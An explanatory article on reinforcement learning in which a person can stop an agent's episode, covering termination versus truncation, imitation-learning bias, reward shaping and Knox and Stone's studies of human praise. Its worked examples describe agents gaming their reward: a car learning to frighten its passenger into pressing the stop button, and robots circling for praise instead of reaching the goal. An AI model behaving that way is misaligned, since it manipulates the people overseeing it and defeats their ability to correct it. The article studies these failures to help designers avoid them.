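# Misalignment between termination events and reward in human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning

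## What it means for a person to end an agent's episode

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it as much numerical reward as possible. Nobody shows the agent the right actions, but over many attempts, called episodes, it shifts towards those that earned more reward. In human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, a person watches the agent and can intervene, most simply by ending an episode. This also ends the agent's chance to earn more reward in that episode, so the person's decision changes what the agent learns, even when the reasons for it have nothing to do with the reward.

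*Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022) introduces a driving game in which the agent steers a car along an endless five-lane road and earns reward by overtaking other vehicles. For our example, we add a passenger who has a button that ends the drive.

At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state. In the game, this is an overhead view of its car and nearby traffic. The agent then picks an action, such as changing lanes, and the game returns a new state and a reward, for example 1 for each vehicle it overtakes and 0 otherwise. The agent chooses actions using a rule called its policy. A policy can involve chance, such as moving left seven times out of ten in a given state and staying put otherwise. Training adjusts the policy. An episode is one run of the task, from a start state to an ending.

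A change of lane earns nothing by itself. It pays off a few steps later, when the car has got past the lorry. Training therefore aims at the return, the sum of the rewards from a given step on, with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Gₜ is the return from step t, Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at step t, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the car overtakes one vehicle on the second step and another on the fifth. The return from the start is 0.9 + 0.9⁴, or about 1.56. If the passenger had ended the drive after the third step, the return would have been 0.9.

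The discount factor also determines how much future return an agent can lose when its episode ends. An agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of 10 if γ is 0.9 and 100 if γ is 0.99.

The return is not known until the rewards have come in, so most algorithms learn to predict it. The value of a state is the expected return from that state under the agent's current policy. Two states with the same reward of zero can differ greatly in value. For example, a car behind a lorry has much better prospects if the lane to its left is open than if there is traffic on both sides.

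### Stopping, taking over and blocking

The passenger's button is only one way to step in, and it helps to keep it apart from two others.

A stop ends the agent's episode. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, study it in its barest form, the emergency stop, which an expert triggers when something bad happens. The agent gets a yes-or-no signal and the run breaks off. A learner can infer that the behaviour should not continue. It cannot infer what to do instead, and, as Pronovost and colleagues point out, many behaviours avoid intervention and are still poor. (A car that never leaves the driveway gives no passenger a reason to press the button.)

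In a takeover, the person controls the machine for a while and the episode continues. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, give the human control for a fixed number of steps, h, with a fixed penalty, after which the agent resumes. They call this "termination" even though the trip continues, an example of how loosely the field uses its terms. *PAKT* (2026) describes the same thing with a robot arm. The operator holds down a button to pause the policy and guides the arm by hand or with an input device. The system logs the intervention as corrective data, and learning continues without a reset.

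Unlike a stop, a takeover leaves an example of what the person would have done. It may also carry other information. Among the earlier systems that *UniIntervene++* (2026) reviews, HG-DAgger lets the supervisor choose when to take over, while Sirius uses takeovers both as corrections and as evidence of how much the person trusts the robot.

A block is a smaller intervention than ending the episode. The person replaces a single action, and the episode continues. A driving instructor does this by pressing a second brake pedal when the learner starts to pull out too early. The car stays in its lane, and the learner is soon driving again. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a collection of small test worlds for safety problems, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) mention overriding the agent's action as an alternative to holding the agent where it stands.

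Blocks, takeovers and stops are not sharply separated. When h equals 1, the takeover of Menkes and colleagues amounts to a block. If the passenger takes the wheel and keeps it until the destination, the takeover is in effect a stop, because the agent never gets control back. The distinctions that matter for learning are whether the agent will act again in that episode and who produced the recorded actions.

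### Two ways to record an ending

When an episode ends, the learning algorithm still has to assign a value to the future that was cut off. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024), the paper on a widely used software library for reinforcement learning environments, distinguishes the two standard ways of doing this by why the episode ended. Termination happens when the agent reaches a state that ends the episode, typically through success or failure at the task, and the algorithm counts all later reward as zero. Truncation happens when a time limit stops an episode that could have continued, so the algorithm still counts the estimated value of the last state.

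The difference enters through bootstrapping, which means using the estimated value of the next state as part of the target for the current one. Write r for the reward just received, s′ for the next state and V(s′) for its estimated value. As Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, set it out, the algorithm moves its estimate for the state it has just left towards one of two targets:

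- r, if it records a termination;
- r + γV(s′), if it records a truncation, exactly as it would in the middle of an episode.

Towers and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish counts as a termination, the agent can learn to cross the line at a speed that would make it hit the wall a second later, because the algorithm assigns no value to anything after a termination. If the finish counts as a truncation, the agent learns to drive as though the race continued, which makes the last lap somewhat slower but much safer.

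A passenger's stop fits neither definition well. It resembles a termination because it responds to what the car did rather than to a time limit, but it also resembles a truncation because it need not mark success or failure at overtaking, and the car could otherwise have kept driving. Pardo and colleagues advise bootstrapping whenever an episode ends for a cause outside the environment, but applying this advice requires deciding whether the passenger belongs to the environment. By the usual convention, the environment includes everything the agent cannot change at will, so the passenger does belong to it. A designer who regards the button as laboratory equipment for protecting the car during training could reasonably conclude that the passenger does not.

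Tennenholtz and colleagues treat a person's stop as termination. After the stop, the agent stays in a final state that yields zero reward until the episode would have run out. It is clearer to use "termination" and "truncation" only for the two ways a programmer can record a stop, and to describe its cause separately. The choice between them determines whether the stop changes the agent's estimate of what its behaviour is worth.

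### Reward, human cost and the stop

The designer rewards the agent for overtaking. Whatever the passenger dislikes about the ride is the human cost of the agent's behaviour, whether or not the reward includes it. If the passenger stops the car because of its driving, the stop is a sign of human cost, but its effect on the agent is a loss of future reward for overtaking. The size of that loss need not match the human cost. The car may squeeze through a narrow gap, collect its reward and frighten the passenger into pressing the button. It may also crawl behind a lorry for an hour, receive no reward and leave the passenger content.

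Tennenholtz and colleagues compare their setting with preference-based reinforcement learning, where people rank examples of behaviour and the algorithm learns from the rankings. In their own setting, people give feedback by ending the episode, and they write that "termination and reward may not align".

Later in the same paper, they write that avoiding termination and maximising reward are "in fact, aligned", because an agent that survives longer can collect more reward. This is compatible with their earlier remark, although it sounds like the opposite. The earlier remark concerns people's reasons for stopping the agent, which may be missing from the reward, while the later one concerns what the agent gains by avoiding stops once they are part of its environment. That gain depends on their model's assumption that every reward lies between 0 and 1, so an extra step can never lower the return,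 as it could if rewards were negative. Even under this assumption, the two goals are only partly aligned, because an agent that maximises return will still make a frightening pass if the reward it expects from the pass exceeds the reward it puts at risk.

Leike and colleagues describe this gap in more general terms. They give each of their test worlds a reward function, which the agent observes, and a performance function, which is hidden from the agent and captures what people actually want it to do. They call a difference between the two a specification problem. The passenger's stop sometimes gives evidence about the performance function, but a person can also press a button for reasons that appear in neither function.

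Menkes and colleagues allow for cases in which the human and the agent both act optimally but still disagree because they follow different reward functions.

Tennenholtz and colleagues argue that a reward function covering a passenger's dislikes may be very hard to design, since nobody has a full list of what makes a passenger uncomfortable, and that a stop is an efficient way to get this information from people. They also have in mind users who leave a recommender system, employees who end their contracts, and operators who watch over the cooling of a data centre. A stop is useful because it requires little effort from the person, but for the same reason the learner has to guess a lot.

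### Reasons for a stop

A stop can diverge from the reward for at least six reasons.

1. The reward leaves out something the person cares about. A car that drives two metres behind the one in front gets to overtake sooner, and the passenger can't bear it.

2. The person expects trouble that has not happened yet. A ball rolls out from between parked cars, the passenger pictures a child running after it, and the drive ends while the road is still empty. Perhaps the car would have braked. Menkes and colleagues note that a person who predicts the agent's actions badly may intervene too little, or without need.

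3. Annoyance builds up. One change of lane bothers nobody, but the ninth in two minutes does, though it is no worse than the first. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, describe a related habit in people who supervise robots: they tend to step in after progress has stalled for a while, and a single bad action explains little about when they do it.

4. People react late. The car swerves, the passenger needs a second to take it in and find the button, and by then the car is cruising quietly in its lane.

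5. The same person judges differently on different days. On the way to the airport a passenger puts up with a manoeuvre that would have ended a Sunday drive.

6. The cause may lie outside the agent's behaviour altogether, as when the garage calls the car in for new tyres. Leike and colleagues list routine maintenance and upgrades beside imminent danger among the occasions for turning an agent off.

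These all look the same to the agent, which observes only that the episode has ended. What it can infer from them depends on what it assumes about the person. The simplest assumption is that the person steps in with probability φ(s, a) when the agent takes action a in state s. Pronovost and colleagues use this assumption in their theory. Tailgating fits this form if the state includes the distance to the car in front, and the rolling ball fits if the state includes the ball.

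A termination probability that depends only on the latest state and action cannot capture annoyance, because the ninth lane change can start from the same state as the first and differ only in what came before it. It cannot capture a late reaction for a similar reason, so Pronovost and colleagues include reaction delay in their experiments, although their theory omits it. Teegavarapu and colleagues instead make the probability depend on a stretch of recent states and actions. This still does not account for a mood the passenger brought into the car, because no record of the driving contains it. In the case of the tyre change, the driving does not affect the probability at all.

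A learner that makes the wrong assumption about why a person ended an episode penalizes the wrong behavior. If the person stops a car some time after it swerves, the learner may penalize the quiet driving that followed the swerve. If the person stops the car because the garage called, the learner may penalize whatever the car was doing at the time.

Drives that nobody stopped are hard to interpret for much the same reasons, since the passenger may have liked the ride or been asleep.

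## How an ending acts as a hidden reward: a three-state test

A task with only three states is enough to show that an ending can change an agent's behaviour. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) introduced it as one of a set of tiny tasks for finding faults in algorithms that learn from people.

The test has three states, A, B and C. From A the agent can only move to B. From B it can go back to A or move on to C, where the episode ends. If the agent never reaches C, the episode times out after ten steps. Each step earns +1 in the version called EarlyTerm+ and -1 in EarlyTerm-.

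With rewards of +1, the agent should move back and forth between A and B until time runs out, for an undiscounted return of 10. The quickest exit returns only 2. With rewards of -1, it should leave at the first chance, for a return of -2 instead of -10. In each case, every step gives the same reward, so the return depends only on when the episode ends.

The algorithms that Freire and colleagues tested are never given these rewards. Most of them must infer a reward or a policy from demonstrations by an optimal expert. Suppose an algorithm always infers positive rewards, whatever the expert does, and counts everything after the ending as zero. Its agent will shuttle in both tasks, matching the expert in EarlyTerm+ but doing as badly as possible in EarlyTerm-. An algorithm that always infers negative rewards leaves early in both tasks and gets the opposite results. Either algorithm could look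 like a good imitator if it were tested on only one of the tasks.

This happened with three implementations of the same method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). Two reached expert level in EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random behaviour in EarlyTerm-. The third succeeded in EarlyTerm- and did worse than random in EarlyTerm+.

A method that learns from comparisons between pairs of clips did well or badly by luck. The implementation compared clips of equal length, which all earn the same reward in these tasks, so the comparisons provided no information about ending early. The agent therefore kept its random initial reward estimates.

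### The fault in imitation learning

Freire and colleagues adapted the example from *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), in which Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues found the problem in GAIL itself. GAIL trains a second program, the discriminator, to estimate the probability D that a given action in a given state came from the expert. The higher D is, the more reward the agent earns. Two common formulas for that reward are -log(1 - D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. With either formula, the algorithm assigns zero to whatever follows the ending, usually without anyone having decided that it should.

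In the original example, the expert goes from a start state to a middle state and then to the goal. A second policy goes from the middle back to the start once before following the expert's route to the goal. Kostrikov and colleagues calculate the rewards that the first formula gives with an ideally trained discriminator. The step back gets a reward of about 0, because the expert never takes it. The step from start to middle gets about 0.30, and the step to the goal about 0.48. With γ at 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 0.77 and the detour has a return of 1.06. Although the discriminator correctly classifies the step back as a mistake, that step lets the agent collect the 0.30 twice.

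Kostrikov and colleagues isolated the effect in an experiment with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop without falling over. They left the discriminator untrained, so it gave D = 0.5 for everything the robot did. The agent therefore earned the same positive reward at every step and received no information about the expert. It still reached about a third of the expert's score, because falling ended the episode and stopped the reward. It even beat behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions directly.

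The same positive reward did not work for a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible. Even with 600 human demonstrations, the agent failed to recover the expert's behaviour, because finishing the task meant giving up reward.

To fix this, they let the algorithm also learn a reward for the state after the ending. They mark that state with a flag so that the discriminator can detect whether the expert's runs reach it. If r_end is the learned reward, an ending now adds γ·r_end/(1 - γ) to the last reward instead of zero. With this change, the arm quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations.

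Another difficulty arises when an episode can end in several ways. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) separates survival tasks, such as staying upright, from completion tasks, and sketches a theoretical argument for why existing reward formulas fail when a completion task has several terminal states. A taxi ride has at least three: the taxi reaches the destination, it collides with something, or the passenger stops the ride. A reward that makes the agent avoid all endings, or seek all of them, can't be right for all three.

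### The implicit price of a stop

In EarlyTerm the agent itself ends the episode. A passenger's stop comes from outside, and the agent can only make it more or less likely. Suppose a car earns a reward r at every step, and after each step the passenger ends the drive with probability p. The programmer records the stop as a termination. The value v of being on the road is then this step's reward plus the discounted value of carrying on, which happens with probability 1 - p:

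v = r + γ(1 - p)v

Solving for v gives

v = r / (1 - γ(1 - p))

The chance of a stop works as an extra discount, with γ(1 - p) in the place of γ. When the stop comes, the agent loses γv, the discounted value of the rest of the drive. That loss is the implicit price of a stop. Nobody chose it, and it appears nowhere in the reward function, but it has the same effect as a deduction of pγv from every reward. (Rearranging the formula gives v = (r - pγv)/(1 - γ), the value of an endless drive with that deduction.)

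This constructed example uses numbers chosen to make the effect visible. The discount factor is 0.99. Fast driving earns 2 per step because the car overtakes more, and gentle driving earns 1.

| Driving and passenger | Reward per step | Chance of a stop per step | Value | Value after subtracting 3 from every reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, nervous passenger | 2 | 0.05 | 33.6 | -16.8 |
| Gentle, either passenger | 1 | 0.001 | 91.0 | -182.0 |
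| Fast, tolerant passenger | 2 | 0.01 | 100.5 | -50.3 |

With the nervous passenger, gentle driving is clearly better. If a gentle car drives fast for one step, it gains 1 in reward but raises the chance of a stop by 0.049. A stop would lose it 90.1 in reward, so the added risk lowers its expected reward by about 4.4. The agent learns to drive gently even though its reward function doesn't include comfort, which is what people hope for when they use stops as feedback.

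The tolerant passenger presses the button after one fast step in a hundred instead of one in twenty, so fast driving now gives the agent the higher return. This passenger may dislike fast driving as much as the nervous one does, but be too polite to stop the car or slow to find the button. The two ways of driving are equally good when the chance of a stop under fast driving is about 0.012 per step. What the agent learns depends on whether the passenger presses more or less often than that, and a person's readiness to press a button is a poor measure of how frightened they are.

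The reward lost to a stop also varies for reasons unrelated to the passenger. It equals the reward still to come, which is 90.1 for the gentle car and only 33.3 for the fast car with its nervous passenger. The agent therefore loses almost three times as much when someone stops the gentle car to take a phone call as when the fast car's passenger panics. On a route with a fixed end, the agent would lose almost nothing from a stop just before arrival, however frightening the manoeuvre that led to it.

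The designer's choice of discount factor matters too. If γ is lowered from 0.99 to 0.9 with the same nervous passenger, fast driving is worth 13.8 and gentle driving 9.9, so the agent goes back to driving fast. If the programmer records stops as truncations, they no longer reduce the value of either driving style. With γ at 0.99, fast driving is then worth 200 and gentle driving 100, the same as if the car had no button.

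This analysis assumes that p, the chance of a stop, is known. In practice, a learner has to estimate it from recorded drives, which introduces error.

### Adding a constant to every reward

A designer might subtract 3 from every reward to make the car hurry. Fast driving still earns 1 more per step than gentle driving, but with the nervous passenger, fast driving is now worth -16.8 and gentle driving -182. Every step on the road now loses reward, so a stop, which used to forfeit future reward, prevents further losses.

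Worse behaviour can then score even higher. In a third way of driving, the car swerves about, earns -2 per step under the original rewards and has a 0.5 chance per step of making the passenger end the drive. This is originally worth -4.0, and no agent would settle on it. After the subtraction it is worth -9.9, the best of the three, so the agent would learn to frighten its passenger into pressing the button.

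The order can change even when all rewards stay positive. Subtracting 0.8 from every reward leaves fast driving with 1.2 per step and gentle driving with 0.2, which puts fast driving ahead, with a value of 20.2 against 18.2. Adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 - γ(1 - p)) to the value. For the nervous passenger, that is 16.8 times c under fast driving and 91.0 times c under gentle driving, because a gentle drive lasts longer and the constant is added at more steps. If nobody ever stopped the car, both would gain 100 times c and their order would stay the same.

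Knox gives the general condition in the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policies unchanged if all possible runs from the same state have the same length. This holds for tasks that never end and tasks that always last a fixed number of steps. It does not hold for ordinary tasks in which reaching a goal or failing ends the episode, or for any task that a person can stop.

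Two of Knox's reward functions for a robot on a grid make a neat pair. The first gives 1 for each move towards the goal and 0 for any other move. Without discounting, the agent does best by stepping away and back again forever, since reaching the goal ends its income. The second gives 0 for a move towards the goal and -1 for any other, which is the first function with 1 subtracted throughout. Now the agent does best by walking straight to the goal. (People who train an agent with praise can create the first situation without meaning to.)

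Designers of driving agents try to set an explicit penalty for bad endings, and they often get it wrong. Knox compares a drive that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. In his illustration, the moving car earns 1 for each of four steps of progress and -1 for the crash, so its return is 3, while the parked car gets 0. Among nine published reward functions for autonomous driving that allowed the comparison, seven gave the crash the higher return. Researchers chose those rewards deliberately, so there is little reason to trust the value of an ending that nobody examined.

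### When extra rewards leave the best policy alone

Designers often add hints to the reward to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping. In the potential-based form, the designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) - Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The agent generally gains reward by moving to a state with a higher score and loses reward by moving back. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that, for tasks that continue indefinitely, hints of this form don't change which policies are best.

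Endings complicate this, as Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, worked out. Over an episode of N steps, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. What remains is

return with shaping = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) - Φ(s₀)

The agent can't change the potential of the first state, Φ(s₀), but the potential of the last state, Φ(s_N), depends on where and when the episode ends, so the agent can earn more by steering towards a particular ending. In Grześ's counterexample, an agent chooses between a goal worth 100 and a goal worth 0. If the worthless goal has a potential of 1,000 and the good one a potential of 10, the agent earns more shaped reward by choosing the worthless goal for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

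The fix is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a slightly broader requirement that the leftover term must not depend on the agent's actions, and zero potential at terminal states is the standard way to ensure this. The rule still works when a passenger can press the stop button anywhere, because Grześ requires a state to have zero potential only in the episodes that end there. The state can keep its usual potential in all other episodes.

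This also explains what went wrong when the designer subtracted 3. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding a constant c to every reward is the same as shaping with a constant potential of c/(γ - 1). For c = -3 and γ = 0.99, the potential is 300 in every state, including the last. In effect, the agent loses 300 points at the start of the drive and regains 300 when it ends, discounted by the time elapsed. The agent benefits from an earlier press of the button because it regains 245 points if the passenger stops the drive after 20 steps, but only about a hundredth of a point after 1,000.

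Setting the last potential to zero cancels the refund. In the constructed example, the agent would lose 3 at every ordinary step and 300 at the step on which the drive ends. Every policy then has a total discounted loss of 300, so fast driving is worth -266.4 and gentle driving -209.0, and gentle driving is again the better policy.

That restores the designer's original problem, including its faults. If the original rewards and the tolerant passenger make fast driving the best policy, it remains the best policy under correct shaping. Shaping can also make learning harder. Müller and Kudenko warn that a large shift of the potential can give every ending a large bonus or penalty early in training, so that the agent heads for any ending or avoids even the good ones.

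Some researchers deliberately give up the guarantee. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) considers a task that gives no reward until the agent reaches a goal. If the potential is zero at the end, every run that misses the goal has the same return, however close it came. The paper's method keeps nonzero potentials at the endings to speed up learning, accepting that the best policy may change. This is riskier when a person can end the run, because the leftover potential becomes a bonus or penalty for being stopped in a particular state.

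### Making an ending look worse than it is

Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward*, changes the learning algorithm rather than the reward. The algorithm usually assigns a value of zero to what follows a termination, which is neutral only if rewards average about zero. If rewards are mostly negative, zero is better than anything the agent can expect from continuing, so failure becomes attractive. Kobayashi therefore sets the value after a termination below the value of continuing.

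The new target starts from the one for a truncation and subtracts a correction U that is never negative:

target = r + γV(s′) - U

U is roughly an eighth of the sum of two gaps when γ is 0.99 and Kobayashi's default setting is used. One is the difference between V(s′) and V(s), which is large when the last step changed the agent's prospects. The other is the difference between V(s) and r/(1 - γ), the value of earning the latest reward forever. Both gaps are small when the agent is in a steady state, so an ending there carries little penalty. A sudden fall should produce a large correction.

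Kobayashi compared the method with the two standard treatments on a double pendulum, which the agent must keep upright, and on a robot arm that must bring its tip to a target. He added constants to the rewards to make them all positive or all negative. These are the mean scores over 12 training runs in one simulator, with a variant of the widely used soft actor-critic algorithm (higher is better):

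| Treatment of the ending | Pendulum, positive rewards | Pendulum, negative rewards | Arm, positive rewards | Arm, negative rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (termination) | 8,662 | 36 | -15.2 | -6.3 |
| Ordinary bootstrapping (truncation) | 9,357 | 6,443 | -6.1 | -7.3 |
| Deliberate underestimate | 9,358 | 8,132 | -7.2 | -8.0 |

A score of 36 is about four steps of balancing. Kobayashi treats this as a failure to learn, reasoning that adding a constant should leave the best policy unchanged. Knox's condition shows that this doesn't hold for a pendulum whose fall ends the episode. After the subtraction, no step earns more than zero, and falling at once avoids the small losses of balancing, so the agent had probably learned its new task quite well.

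The underestimate did far better on the pendulum with negative rewards, and it also helped with a second algorithm for which ordinary bootstrapping failed. But on four harder simulated tasks with the soft actor-critic variant, ordinary bootstrapping had the higher mean score on all four.

A test on a physical robot more closely resembles a person stopping an episode. The robot hung from a bar and had to swing its joints in unison, and an episode ended in failure when any motor drew more than one ampere. The reward was always negative and didn't include the current, so it left out the cause of the ending, much as a reward can leave out a passenger's discomfort. When the value after the ending was set to zero, the robot learned to fail as fast as possible. With ordinary bootstrapping, it kept repeating the failure. It learned to swing while keeping the current down only with the underestimate,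 though Kobayashi ran just three trials of each treatment.

The method may not help in the constructed drive. Each step of steady driving looks like the next, and if the moment of the stop does too, both gaps shrink to zero as the estimates converge, and the correction vanishes. Fast driving is then worth 200 and gentle driving 100, as under truncation, and the passenger's stops don't affect the choice.

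Underestimating the value of an ending pushes the agent to look for a different one. A designer wants this after a failure, but after a success the agent may keep searching for something better. Kobayashi accepts this as the lesser evil, and the correction for steady states is meant to limit it. With his other algorithm, however, the arm still scored -11.4 under negative rewards, against -8.6 when endings were given the usual value of zero. A passenger may stop the car because it has reached the right street or because the last corner was terrifying, and an algorithm that undervalues every stop will teach the car to avoid both.

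## Trainers whose praise taught an agent to avoid the goal

In the cases so far, a designer wrote the reward in advance. A person can also supply it live by praising and scolding the agent. If the task ends when the agent reaches its goal, the praise ends too, so a trainer who praises generously can teach the agent to avoid the goal. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, examined this problem in four user studies and two analyses of older training data.

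In the main task, a simulated robot called Kermitbot had to find water in a 30-cell grid-world maze on a web page. It moved up, down, left or right about once every 0.8 seconds, and the shortest path to the water took 19 moves. Participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, pressed one key to reward the robot and another to punish it. The keys counted as +1 and -1, though participants never saw these numbers. They knew that rapid presses sent a stronger signal and that the robot had to reach the water as fast as possible, but they could choose how to teach it.

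### From key presses to a plan

Knox and Stone had introduced TAMER, a three-step method for learning from such presses, in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009).

1. People press late, so TAMER credits each press to what the agent was doing shortly before. In the maze, it looked back between 0.15 and 0.4 seconds.
2. From these credited presses it fits a model, R̂(s, a), that predicts how much reward the trainer will give for action a in state s.
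3. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted reward and ignores everything that might follow. This amounts to a discount factor of zero.

VI-TAMER keeps the first two steps and replaces the third with value iteration, a standard planning method. It treats the model of the trainer as a reward function and repeatedly updates the value of every cell:

V(s) ← max over a of [R̂(s, a) + γV(s′)]

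Each update sets a cell's value to the predicted praise for the best move plus the discounted value of the cell that move leads to. The program had the map and swept through all 30 cells about 40 times between moves, so the robot behaved almost optimally under its current model of the trainer. If it still failed to find the water, the problem was what it was maximising. With γ at 0, VI-TAMER chooses the same actions as TAMER.

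### Positive circuits

People who train agents tend to give more praise than punishment. Knox and Stone cite an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal in which 16 of 18 trainers gave more positive than negative rewards during the first quarter of training, when the agent was usually at its worst. In two of Knox and Stone's earlier datasets, 45 of 46 trainers gave more praise than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of these 46 trainers praised agents that couldn't clear ten lines in a game of Tetris.

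This matters because an agent can usually return to a place it has already been. Knox and Stone call such a loop a positive circuit if its rewards sum to more than zero. Without discounting, an agent can collect unlimited reward by repeating the loop forever, whereas any route to the goal earns a finite amount.

The three states A, B and C from the earlier test are enough for a constructed example. A trainer wants the agent to go from A to B and on to C, where the episode ends. She gives +1 for the step from A to B and celebrates with five presses, or +5, when the agent reaches C. When it steps back from B to A, she scolds it mildly, for -0.5. All of this is sensible teaching, but a trip from B to A and back to B now earns +0.5 in total. An agent standing at B can finish or circle:

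| Discount factor | Value of going to C | Value of circling for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | -0.5 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 5 | 24.6 |
| 1 | 5 | unlimited |

Circling becomes the better choice once γ passes about 0.95. At 0.99, the trainer would have to press the reward key about 25 times at C to make finishing worthwhile, and at 1 no number of presses would be enough. She could also scold the agent harder for stepping back. If that penalty were greater than 1, the total reward around the loop would be negative and the agent would finish at any discount factor. In a real maze, she would have to keep the total reward below zero around every loop, including ones she has never noticed.

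### What happened when the goal ended the episode

Knox and Stone first tested the idea on old data from mountain car, a standard task in which a weak car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. Nineteen people had trained TAMER agents to do this, which produced 19 models of human reward. Knox and Stone froze these models and used each to train a second learning algorithm for 4,000 episodes at each of 15 discount factors. They ended any episode that reached 400 steps.

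All 19 models led to the worst possible score in the final 500 episodes with γ at 1, and 18 did with γ at 0.99. Every model also predicted more praise per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, so the agents had become better at earning praise by failing at the task. When Knox and Stone watched five of them, each repeated roughly the same circuit until time ran out.

However, the trainers had taught short-sighted agents and might have pressed the keys differently if the car had started circling in front of them. In the maze, Knox and Stone therefore fixed the discount factor before training began, so each participant trained an agent that was already using it. Training stopped when the robot had reached the water five times or after 300 steps. After exclusions for incomplete data or too little feedback, 42 participants remained, with 10, 8, 10, 7 and 7 at discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and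 1, respectively.

The success rate fell as the discount factor (γ) rose. The reported significance levels imply that all 10 robots reached the water five times at γ = 0, 7 of 8 did so at 0.7, 5 of 10 at 0.9 and only 1 of 7 at 1. The drop from 0 to 0.7 could easily be chance (p = 0.44, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the discount factor had no effect). The drops from 0 to 0.9 (p = 0.03) and from 0 to 1 (p = 0.0006) are harder to attribute to chance, even with groups this small.

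At every discount factor, the robots that never found the water had received a higher ratio of praise to punishment than the robots that did. Positive circuits should produce this pattern, which is the opposite of what we would expect if praise tracked success. Two thirds of the participants gave more praise than punishment overall, but most of those who trained at discount factors of 0.99 and above gave more punishment. One participant who trained at 0.9 remarked that the robot hardly responded to anything but punishment. Some people evidently noticed the problem and adapted.

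Adapting often wasn't enough. Knox and Stone searched each trainer's finished reward model for positive circuits, which are loops whose rewards sum to more than zero, and found at least one in 35 of 42 models, or 83.3%. (A preview near the start of the article gives 86.6%, but the detailed results match those in their earlier conference paper, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*.) Even among trainers who mostly punished, half had created one. All seven models without one came from trainers who gave less than 0.63 units of praise per unit of punishment.

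### Removing the ending

A designer could make every key press give negative reward, so that the robot could not gain reward by looping. Knox and Stone reject this because the robot would then seek any ending, and the trainer could no longer tell it which endings are good. Instead, they removed the ending. In the continuing version of the maze, a robot that reaches the water is moved back to the start, and its learning algorithm treats the next run as part of the same stream of experience.

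In the constructed example, the step to C now earns +5 and returns the agent to A. With γ at 0.99, repeatedly finishing the route is worth 301 from B, against 24.6 for circling. The correct route earns an average of 3 per step and the loop only 0.25, and over a long horizon this average determines which behaviour is best. The trainer therefore only has to praise the correct route more per step than anything else the agent might do, and no longer has to keep every loop below zero. As in any task that never ends, adding a constant to all her rewards would not change the best behaviour.

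The remedy resembles truncation, except that the agent counts the value of the start state instead of the state where the episode stopped.

Knox and Stone repeated the experiment with this version and larger groups, of 20, 21, 20, 23 and 23 participants after exclusions. With γ at 0.99, 19 of 23 robots reached the water five times, the highest rate of any group. At 0.9, 14 of 20 did. At 1, 12 of 23 did, which is unsurprising because the undiscounted return of an endless task is generally infinite and can't be used to tell good routes from bad ones. No two groups differed significantly at the usual 5% threshold, though 0.99 and 1 came closest (p = 0.057). Among discount factors below 1, higher values no longer visibly hurt performance.

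At discount factors up to 0.9, robots that received proportionally more praise now did better, as one would naively expect. At 0.99 and 1, the relationship was also positive but not significant.

### What short-sighted learning costs

If reaching the goal still ends the episode, the easy fix is to keep the discount factor low. Every earlier system that learned from human reward had done this to some degree. All but one used values between 0 and 0.9. The exception used 0.99, but its steps lasted only five milliseconds, so a reward one second away shrank to about an eighth of its size. According to Knox and Stone, nobody had pointed out this pattern before.

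A short-sighted agent needs the trainer to judge every move. In the constructed example, an agent with γ = 0 finishes because the celebration at C is one step away. If C were 19 steps away and the trainer praised only the arrival, the agent would have nothing to guide its first 18 moves. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) makes the same point about TAMER, which assumes that the trainer has already taken future rewards into account and learns a bad policy if the trainer has not. The survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) adds that later studies found TAMER failed to learn as environments became more complex, and links its trouble with varying feedback to this short-sightedness.

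Knox and Stone found a further problem when they tested the robots that had succeeded in the continuing maze. They placed each robot in ten cells off the shortest path, some of which it might never have visited. Of the 19 robots trained with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, 18 reached the water from all ten cells, and robots trained with lower discount factors did so less often. Then they blocked the shortest path two cells before the water. Nine of the 19 robots trained at 0.99 found another way, compared with one of 14 at 0.9, one of 12 at 1, and none at 0 or 0.7.

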